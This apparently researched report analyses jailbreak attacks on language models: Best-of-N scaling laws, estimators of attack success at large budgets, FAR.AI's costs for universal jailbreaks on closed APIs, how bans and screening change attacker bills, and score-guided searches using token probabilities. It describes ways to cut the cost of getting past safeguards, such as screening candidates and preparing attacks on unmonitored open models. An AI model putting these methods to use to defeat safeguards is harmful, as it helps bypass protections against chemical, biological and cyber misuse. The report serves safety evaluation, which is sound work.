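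Suppose two models each give a harmful answer on 1% of first attempts. For the first model, *p* is 0.01 for every request. For the second, *p* varies across requests according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which has the same average.

| Attempts per request | Success if *p* is always 0.01 | Success if *p* follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
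| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

On the second model, about 6% of requests have a chance of success above 1 in 20 per attempt, and they account for about two thirds of first-attempt successes. Half the requests have a chance below about 1 in 16,000, and a third are below one in a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures. To succeed on 90% of requests, an attacker needs up to 230 attempts per request against the first model and up to about 95 billion against the second.

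After 1,000 failures on one request to the second model, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is only about 1 in 10,000, because the request is probably one of the hard ones. The attacker can switch to an easier request if any harmful answer will do, but otherwise has to keep trying.

### The power law in real attacks

The best-known measurements come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They used software to send each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. A language model graded the replies, and people reviewed those it flagged. The attack needed only API access.

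The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models and these figures are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about how success grows with the number of attempts. When the testers made each of the 159 requests to Claude once in plain words, it gave a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). Within 100 attempts, the rate was 41%. On GPT-4o, a run of 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

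On three models, 500 randomly altered versions of a text request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 repetitions of the same words. But a wording that had succeeded once worked only about 20% of the time when the testers sent it again. So although the attack has almost no fixed cost, it doesn't produce a universal jailbreak that the finder can reuse for a cent.

Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When success is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate, so their finding matches the power law derived above. They used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

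In February 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the source of this power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The failure rate on a single request should fall exponentially with independent attempts, so a power law in the average was puzzling. They plotted the data from the Best-of-N experiments separately for each request and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on every one, with the power law appearing only in the average across requests.

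Schaeffer and colleagues also proved a more general result than the Beta calculation. Under mild conditions, average failure falls as *k*⁻ᵇ if and only if the distribution of *p* behaves like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ close to zero. The rest of the distribution can have almost any shape. An ordinary Beta distribution didn't fit the real data well, because the highest single-attempt chances were often only 1% or 10%. They therefore used similar distributions with an extra parameter for the upper limit.

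This result also explains why Meta's small Llama 3 8B model was an exception, with attack success growing faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests remained to slow the growth in average success.

The same pattern appears when language models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems, so it isn't specific to safeguards. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that test design is partly responsible, because people who build test sets deliberately include items ranging from easy to hard. If so, the exponent depends on the chosen requests as well as the model, and a developer can't assume that the same exponent applies to the requests real attackers make.

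### Predicting large budgets from small tests

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from a smaller number. Measuring each request's success rate over, say, 100 attempts and using it to calculate the result for 1,000 underestimates the risk. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is assigned a zero chance of success, no matter how many more attempts are made. Many such requests have a chance of 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 per attempt, and they are the ones that matter when an attacker makes more attempts.

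SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, uses the whole set of requests to estimate how many of these small chances there are. The tester counts the successes on each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The success rate after *n* attempts then gives a prediction for a larger number *N*:

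success at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ.

For the second model in the table, success at 100 attempts is 21.7% and α is 0.1. The formula predicts 37.8% at 1,000 attempts, close to the exact 37.3%. A small α means slow growth. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that it means fast growth, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

In tests on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case where the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

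The experiments also showed that an attack that works better on the first attempt can work worse over many, so a developer who compares attacks at one attempt could prepare for the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text was at first less successful than one that used a specially trained model. By the 15th attempt it was more successful, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

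Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For 95% success in three test cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are accurate enough for planning, but the testers had already measured 200 attempts per request, and the largest actual number was less than two and a half times that. Each estimate also applies to only one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

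### The dispute over the curve's shape

Predictions much further out depend on what the curve does there, and researchers disagree about that. In March 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that a strong attack changes the kind of growth. They sampled many replies to harmful requests, with and without adversarial text added to the prompt. Without it, the failure rate fell as a power of *k*. With it, failure on some models fell much faster, roughly as

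*k*⁻ᵛ *e*⁻ᵘᵏ,

where *v* and *u* are constants. The second factor is exponential and eventually dominates.

Their explanation again concerns the hardest requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, the average failure rate follows a power law. If the attack lifts every request above some minimum chance, the exponential factor appears. Even a tiny minimum has a large effect after many attempts. Adding a minimum of 0.1% to the second model in the table raises the success rate on the first attempt only from 1.0% to 1.1%, but it raises the rate after 1,000 attempts from 37% to 77%, and after 10,000 attempts from 50% to more than 99.99%.

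The main trends in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* held for models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The curve clearly bent away from a power law for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but under attack it stayed close to one for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged both the power law and the exponential ending. Its "trap model" borrows from the physics of glass, where a particle has to escape over an energy barrier. Each request has a basic barrier against a harmful reply, and each random change to the request adds another barrier of random height. The chance of success falls exponentially with the total height. Because the heights roughly follow a bell curve across requests, fewer requests have an extremely small chance of success than under a Beta distribution.

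If this is right, the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli fitted the trap model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the failure rate at up to 10,000. On two AI models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one and nearly 2 on the other. The trap model has more parameters than the Beta method (five versus two), but it also did better on requests left out of the fit.

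Biroli attributes the final exponential decline to the test set's finite size. With *P* requests, the failure rate is an average of *P* exponential curves. After many attempts, only the hardest request still contributes much, so the failure rate after *k* attempts is close to (1 − *p*)ᵏ/*P*, where *p* is that request's chance of success per attempt. Every finite test set whose requests can all succeed must end this way, whatever the pattern for harmful requests in general. When Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

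Halder and colleagues have shown that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve on weaker models, and their theorem follows from its assumptions. They haven't shown that the minimum chance of success holds for requests they didn't test. A strong attack also makes the hardest request in a test set easier, so the curve for that set would reach its exponential tail sooner even if no general minimum existed. Their comparison of attacked and unattacked models can't show which explanation is correct.

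Biroli has good evidence against a fixed exponent, but only for open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an API customer can't do, although a smaller test with altered text gave similar results. The trap model also excludes attacks that improve their wording step by step, and Halder and colleagues used adversarial text from such attacks. Biroli therefore offers a plausible alternative explanation of their result, but hasn't tested it on their data. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) fits another shape, a saturating curve, with computation in place of attempts.

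Mistakes by automated judges make all of these curves harder to interpret. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it would record a success on nearly every request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. These false successes would look exactly like the minimum chance of success in Halder and colleagues' theory.

Real judges can be much worse than that. A human audit of 500 replies in Biroli's study found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli repeated the predictions with the stricter judge and they held up, although the fitted numbers changed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), testers sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. Three automated methods scored 50%, 80% and 100% of the requests as successes, while manual inspection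 put the figure at about 42%.

Judge errors can also make a curve look flatter than it is. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once their judge marked an attempt as successful, and some of those judgments were wrong. The success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off because testing had stopped too early. Developers need to rule out this error before they rely on a plateau. Even with a perfect judge, they can't tell from 10,000 failed attempts whether the chance of success is zero or one in a million.

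### When the defender spends more too

In all these experiments, the model under attack stays the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both use more computation. They worked mostly with classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email, because it is easy to tell when an attack has made a classifier give the wrong answer. The defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked examples to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%.

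They then measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of defensive training. On logarithmic scales, the attacker's computation rose with the defender's at a slope below 1 for every model size. With a slope of one half, for example, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation increases the computation the attacker needs by only a factor of ten. Doubling the computation on both sides therefore favored the attacker.

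Among models with defensive training, larger ones took more computation to train, but the computation needed to attack them rose by more. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Without defensive training, larger models weren't consistently harder to attack.

These slopes don't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, and that training protects it against many later attacks. The main attack in these experiments worked on one input at a time, so the attacker had to repeat the work for each new input. A universal jailbreak would remove that disadvantage. An attacker can also choose a method that the defender didn't train against. When Howe and colleagues moved the adversarial text from the end of the prompt to the beginning, the training gave little protection at any model size.

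The results apply most directly to classifiers, including the filters that providers put around a chatbot. The experiments included only initial tests on models that write text, and didn't cover several defences used together. They support the general point that more attempts and more defensive training both have steady effects, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much protection another million dollars would buy for a current model.

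### What a release decision needs

A developer can learn very little from an attack's success rate at one attempt. In the Best-of-N experiments, which used 159 harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none when asked once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%). After 10,000 attempts per request, Gemini had answered 50% of them and Claude 78%.

A developer can also lower the first-attempt success rate without doing much to stop attackers who try many times. Suppose the developer of the second model in the table completely blocks the easiest 6% of requests. Success on the first attempt falls by about two thirds, from 1% to 0.35%. But success at 10,000 attempts falls only from 50% to 44%, because the other requests are as easy as before.

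Some developers now report the share of test scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, as well as the share of individual attempts that succeeded. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), individual attempts rarely worked in any of the domains tested, but a persistent automated search succeeded in most scenarios in cybersecurity and influence operations, and in fewer than half in biology and chemistry. The single-attempt figures alone would have hidden most of that difference between domains.

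The number of attempts that matters depends on how attackers can access the model. A provider that closes accounts after 50 suspicious requests needs to know the success rate at 50 attempts and at a few multiples of 50, while a developer who publishes the weights needs to know the rate at far more attempts. The same model could therefore be acceptable behind an API but too risky to make downloadable, even if attackers only keep retrying. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose several attempt budgets beforehand and report the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. It also warns that success rates grow differently for near-identical attempts, independent random changes and attacks that learn from earlier replies.

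To settle the shape of the curve, testers would have to publish the number of successes on each request, along with the average, and continue sampling after the first success. They would also need thousands of requests, since a single request makes up 0.25% of a set of 400. People would have to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies, because a judge with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about ten errors for every true success when the true success rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers could then run the kind of attack that Halder and colleagues used on larger and larger sets of requests. If the exponential part begins after more attempts as the set grows, the size of the test set explains it. If it always begins after the same number of attempts, the attack has given even the hardest requests a minimum chance of success.

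## What it costs to break a well-defended API

A well-defended API uses filters, bans and patches as well as the model's trained refusals, so sending one request thousands of times is a poor way to attack it. A universal jailbreak is more useful because the attacker only has to find it once.

The most detailed prices for universal jailbreaks come from FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard. Timm and colleagues attacked four closed models through their ordinary APIs: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

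### Random search and expert search

The testers began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by hand.

The testers used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in three rounds. To pass the first round, a combination had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain. To pass the second, it had to work on at least half of 24 new ones. The testers then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as universal there if it worked on 75% of them.

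| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated floor $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated floor $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the whole random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in any one domain, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack as working in every domain.

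Experience helped a lot against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random candidates were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Someone with the expert's knowledge would need one or two candidates on average, and would spend most of the money checking that they worked. The same knowledge produced nothing against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier.

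The two weaker models withstood the attacks only in biology. When the testers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's API blocked at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Neither API blocked any of the explosives or cyber requests this way. This suggests that both companies aimed their separate filters mainly at biology. Filters can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the attacks in explosives, where its API blocked only about one in twelve requests without a jailbreak.

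The automated judges may also have missed some biology jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, they missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. They can't have been spread quite evenly, since ten expert-built jailbreaks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, "none found" in biology is weaker evidence for Grok and Gemini than it looks. The risk of missed jailbreaks is smaller for the companies with stronger defenses, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

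### The cost formula

An average over 63 jailbreaks doesn't describe an attacker who needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the bill for someone who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first that proves reliable. With their settings filled in, the formula is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *D*.

The first term, *c*, is the price per attempt: what the provider charges, on average, for one request and its reply.

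The term in brackets is the number of tests per candidate. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. A share *s* of candidates passes this screen and gets the other 95 tests. The total of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of tests that gives at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one with a rate of 85%.

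The attacker tries *N*/*W* candidates on average, where *N* is the size of the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. If 50 out of 1,000 would pass, the average is 20. Candidates that worked on half the requests or fewer add nothing to *W*, and borderline ones add less than you would expect from their raw success rate.

*D* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten successes may be ten different weaknesses or ten versions of one trick, so the formula measures how many techniques each pair has in common, as a share of all the techniques in either. If *n* equally good jailbreaks all overlap by a share *r*, then

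*D* = 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*.

Ten jailbreaks that overlap by half give a *D* of 5.5, and ten with no overlap give a *D* of 1.

Suppose an attempt costs five cents, each candidate takes 15 tests on average, the attacker goes through 20 candidates, and *D* is 2. The estimate is 0.05 × 15 × 20 × 2 = $30.

The correction for duplicates is the most doubtful part of the formula. It probably makes the estimated cost too high for an attacker who tries candidates at random. If 50 in 1,000 candidates work, that attacker needs about 20 tries to find the first, whether or not the 50 resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the provider, which may be able to block ten versions of one trick with a single fix.

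Cheap screening saves a lot of money, as the formula's results for the two weaker models show.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
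| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening cuts the cost of a chemistry jailbreak on Grok to a seventh. Without it, every candidate takes 103 tests. If the screen rejects hardly any good candidates, a sevenfold saving means the average candidate took about 15 tests, so roughly 7% must have passed the screen. On Gemini, where fewer than 2% passed, the saving is nearly elevenfold. Screening therefore saves more against better defences, up to a limit of about 13 times (103/8), because every candidate still takes 8 tests to screen.

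Too much screening also wastes money. Cutting the test requests per candidate from eight to three lowers the typical price across domains from $164 to $122 for Grok and from $393 to $285 for Gemini. With 30 requests, the price rises to $323 for Grok and $979 for Gemini.

These prices depend on how they are calculated, so anyone quoting one should state the method. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a plain average of $24, while the formula gives $206 with screening and $954 without it. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the testers tried, so the ranking is far more dependable than any single price.

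### The $14,200 floor

When no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replaced the zero with 3, following a statistical rule of thumb. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would. This gives the floor of $14,200, which would roughly double if a search twice as large also found nothing. The floor is the same for all four models wherever the search failed, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any company's defences.

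The floor also applies only to the average attacker, and a lucky one could fall well below it. If exactly 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, attackers would try about 330 on average, but about one in four would succeed within the first 100.

More importantly, the floor doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt. The testers left these out because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

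The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's techniques, test requests and judges. The $58 excludes the work of the project's 11 technical contributors and the outside specialists who helped them. For attackers without those tools, the team regards its figures as a comparison between models, not an absolute price. The formula also leaves out banned accounts.

Newer tests use other measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These figures don't convert into the price of a universal jailbreak, since a few attacks may nearly always work even when the average is low. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that also measures whether models still answer harmless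 requests. The FAR.AI test didn't measure this, so a provider could have done very well in it by blocking every question about chemistry.

### Hours of expert work

Specialists have broken some of the models that withstood the random search. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's experts later needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. At the earlier hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, six hours would cost $900, far less than $14,200. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI updated its safeguards before FAR.AI tested the model, and few people have the institute's experience.

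Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, from OpenAI's own safety documentation, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and acted against them before release. The public model that held in July had therefore already been through several rounds of expert attack. Similarly, Anthropic had already repaired Fable 5 after the June jailbreak.

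The institute's 10-minute and 7-hour jailbreaks both concerned biological misuse, on two systems released six months apart. In the first test, the tester found and used an attack that was already public. In the second, the tester had to invent one. The 10 minutes are close to the time needed for each reuse of a known attack, while the 7 hours were spent on development that need not be repeated for each use. This partly explains the roughly fortyfold difference. The increase is still progress, because the second system's provider had blocked the public attacks. But if the new attack leaked, the next person might again need only minutes, until the provider fixed the weakness.

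In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, called expert time "a pretty rough metric". Davies also reported that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. A company's choice of what to defend can affect the time needed to break its model as much as half a year of progress does.

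Attackers spent much longer on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In a public trial in February 2025, participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours attacking a model behind these classifiers, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. That person spent only a small part of those hours. The total also includes the time of many people who failed, so it isn't an estimate of how long one jailbreak takes.

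One success is also too few for a precise estimate. If successes arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for one success in 3,700 hours runs from one in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000. The trial showed that a crowd of motivated people had great difficulty, but not how long the most skilled team would need. The institute's tests are better evidence about that.

In February 2026, researchers at the institute reported an automated attack that found a universal jailbreak using 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

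The $330 is a marginal cost that covers only the queries. Developing the attack would have cost $144,000, more than 400 times as much, if it took two researchers three months of full-time work at $150 an hour. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for that work, but someone who obtained the finished program would not. The $330 is therefore closer to the full cost of breaking a well-defended API when the attack program is public, and misleadingly low when almost nobody can build one. The exemption from bans also affects the cost, and its effect is easier to calculate.

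### Adding the cost of bans

Let *c* be the price of a query, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *q* the chance that it leads to a ban, and *A* the price of a new account. Every query costs *c* plus an expected loss of *qA*, and the attacker needs 1/*p* queries on average. The expected cost of a success is therefore

(*c* + *qA*)/*p*.

Take a query price of $0.0005, which is what $330 for 660,000 queries comes to, and a success chance of 1 in 100,000. Without bans, a success costs $50. If the provider bans an account every 500 queries and a new one costs $20, the attacker also uses up 200 accounts. The cost rises to

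(0.0005 + 20/500) × 100,000 = $4,050.

Nearly all of this cost is the price of accounts. Free queries would save the attacker only $50, while doubling the price of an account would add $4,000. At these prices, bans cost the attacker more than queries unless the provider catches fewer than one query in 40,000.

| Queries before a ban | Account costs $2 | Account costs $20 | Account costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
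| No bans | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 5,000 | $90 | $450 | $4,050 |
| 500 | $450 | $4,050 | $40,050 |
| 50 | $4,050 | $40,050 | $400,050 |

A provider can multiply the attacker's bill without making the model any better at refusing, either by detecting attacks sooner (moving down the table) or by checking identities so that accounts are harder to replace (moving right). For the institute's automated attack, a ban every 500 queries would have used up 1,320 accounts. At $20 each, those accounts would have raised the bill from $330 to $26,730.

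Strict bans also hurt honest customers. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless query in 10,000 and the provider bans at the first flag, a business that sends 10,000 queries a day will lose its account within a day or two on average. Providers therefore have to wait for several flags or have a person review the account before banning it, which gives attackers more queries per account.

Bans are also less effective against attackers who can prepare elsewhere. They might develop the attack on a model that nobody monitors and send the target only the most promising attempts. If that raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the cost falls from $4,050 to $40.50, even though the provider bans just as often. A finished jailbreak that the filters don't recognise rarely leads to a ban. Monitoring makes finding a jailbreak expensive, but it protects against later use only if the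 provider also finds and repairs the weakness.

### The quality of jailbroken answers

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, a loss that Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the jailbreak tax. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, they measured it by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking those models. In the worst case, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 92%.

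Jailbreaking can make a model less accurate, which raises the price of each correct answer. If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 40%, the attacker pays twice as much for each one. The larger problem is often that the attacker can't tell which answers are right. A programmer can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a novice with faulty laboratory instructions may lose weeks before noticing the error.

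Providers can no longer count on this effect. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that it shrinks as models become more capable. The expert tests support this finding. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and Penligent reports that the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 didn't seem to reduce its performance on public hacking tests. Timm and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of the answers in their test, so their prices are for getting the model to comply, whether or not its answer is useful. With the strongest models, a useful answer probably doesn't cost much more.

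### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Attackers can use a language model in place of a human tester, so the cost of an attack depends partly on how strong that model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. It found that success depended on the capability gap between them and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

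If that pattern holds, people with fixed skills will find each new generation of models harder to manipulate. But in the institute's data from a public competition where people attacked many models, a standard measure of capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to the work companies put into classifiers and training, and expects determined attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods.

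The two findings can both be true. Panfilov and colleagues used attacking models that mimic human testers, and a more capable target may detect their attempts more easily. People in a competition can look for inputs that a filter handles badly, and making the model behind the filter more capable doesn't fix that. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that the smaller model monitoring it can't.

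The gap also depends on which models an attacker can use. Since the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, attackers have had an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models of that time. They can use it without being banned, and they pay only to run it.

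## What token probabilities and other extra outputs save the attacker

Most of the attacks covered so far need only the text of the model's replies. Some APIs also return token probabilities, show some of the model's reasoning or let customers adjust how the model picks its words. Developers use these features for ordinary work, but an attacker can use them to guide the search for a jailbreak or to copy the model.

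### How a score guides a search

Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password shows how many guesses extra output can save an attacker. If the computer only accepts or rejects each guess, the attacker may have to try all 456,976 combinations. If it also reports how many letters are right, the attacker can change one letter at a time, keep every improvement and finish within 104 guesses.

An attacker learns little from a language model's refusal about how close the request came to succeeding. Suppose one wording of a harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and another succeeds twice. Both almost always produce a refusal, so an attacker who sees only text needs roughly 20,000 attempts with each to be reasonably sure which is better. If the API returns the probability that the model will start to comply, one query for each wording may be enough.

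Real searches gain less than this. Unlike the letters of a password, the words in a prompt affect one another, so the attacker can't correct each one separately, and a search can get stuck on a wording that no small change improves. A model may also start to comply and then stop, or give a useless answer. APIs typically return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so the token the attacker is watching may not appear until the wording is already fairly good.

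If a filter blocks a request before the model writes anything, as Google's did in biology, the attacker gets no token probabilities to use as a score. Extra outputs should therefore help most against models that rely on trained refusals.

An attacker can also use the text of a reply as a rough score, because a partial answer is closer to success than a flat refusal. A second language model can then read the replies and suggest better wordings. The practical value of token probabilities depends on how much they add to this.

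### Comparing attacks by computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured three kinds of attack by the number of arithmetic operations each uses. The gradient attack uses the model's weights to find promising changes to the input. The refinement attack has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the template attack puts the request into ready-made texts. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token.

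Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of that size, were as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Operations per request to reach 50% success | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The weights | 400 trillion | 73% |
| Refinement | Text replies | 39 trillion | 97% |
| Template | Text replies | 23 trillion | 94% |

The attack that used the most information about the model also cost the most. At every step, it ran the model on 128 slightly different inputs before choosing one. Its cost rose 20-fold between the versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, while the template attack's cost rose less than threefold.

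These differences amount to very little money. A gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one processor, and the other attacks took an hour or less. If the processor rented for $1 an hour, the gradient attack would cost at most five cents per request and the others at most half a cent. An attacker would probably care more about the expertise each attack requires.

An attacker who can't get a closed model's weights can run the gradient search on an open model and send the result to the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B as the open model. The attack worked on 15% of the requests in the HarmBench test set and 6% of those in JailbreakBench. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more steps would have added little.

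The paper's set-up section names Tulu3-8B-DPO as the model used for the search, but its results, table captions and figures name Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the search more likely used the smaller Qwen model. That model has only a sixteenth of the target's parameters, and a better-matched model might have produced attacks that transfer more often.

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of attack across several model families and also found that prompting methods tended to use computation more efficiently than optimisation methods. To find out why, they started both kinds of method from the same state and compared their next changes to the prompt, and found that the prompting methods made more progress.

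The saturating curves that Wang and colleagues fitted are useful for thinking about what a score might change. In its simplest form, such a curve is

success = *S* × (1 − *e*^(−*C*/*K*)),

where *C* is the computation the attacker has used, *S* is the highest success rate the attack can approach and *K* sets how quickly it gets there. After spending *K*, the attacker has reached 63% of the ceiling, and after 3*K*, 95%. A score that halves *K* saves half the computation, which may be worth a few cents. A score that raises *S* lets the attacker succeed on requests that were out of reach at any price.

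In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. One was a random search that needs no gradients and keeps a change only if it improves a score based on token probabilities. It succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for the gradient attack and 13% for an attack that rewrites prompts, and it used the least computation. When they added a filter against unnatural text and adapted the attacks to it, the random search still succeeded on 82% of requests.

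"Optimisation" covers very different methods, so this result need not contradict the other two papers. A simple search guided by a score can be a very good use of computation even when gradients are a poor one. The prompting attacks also faced different conditions. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model safety instructions and tested several models with strong refusals, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B easy to break by any method.

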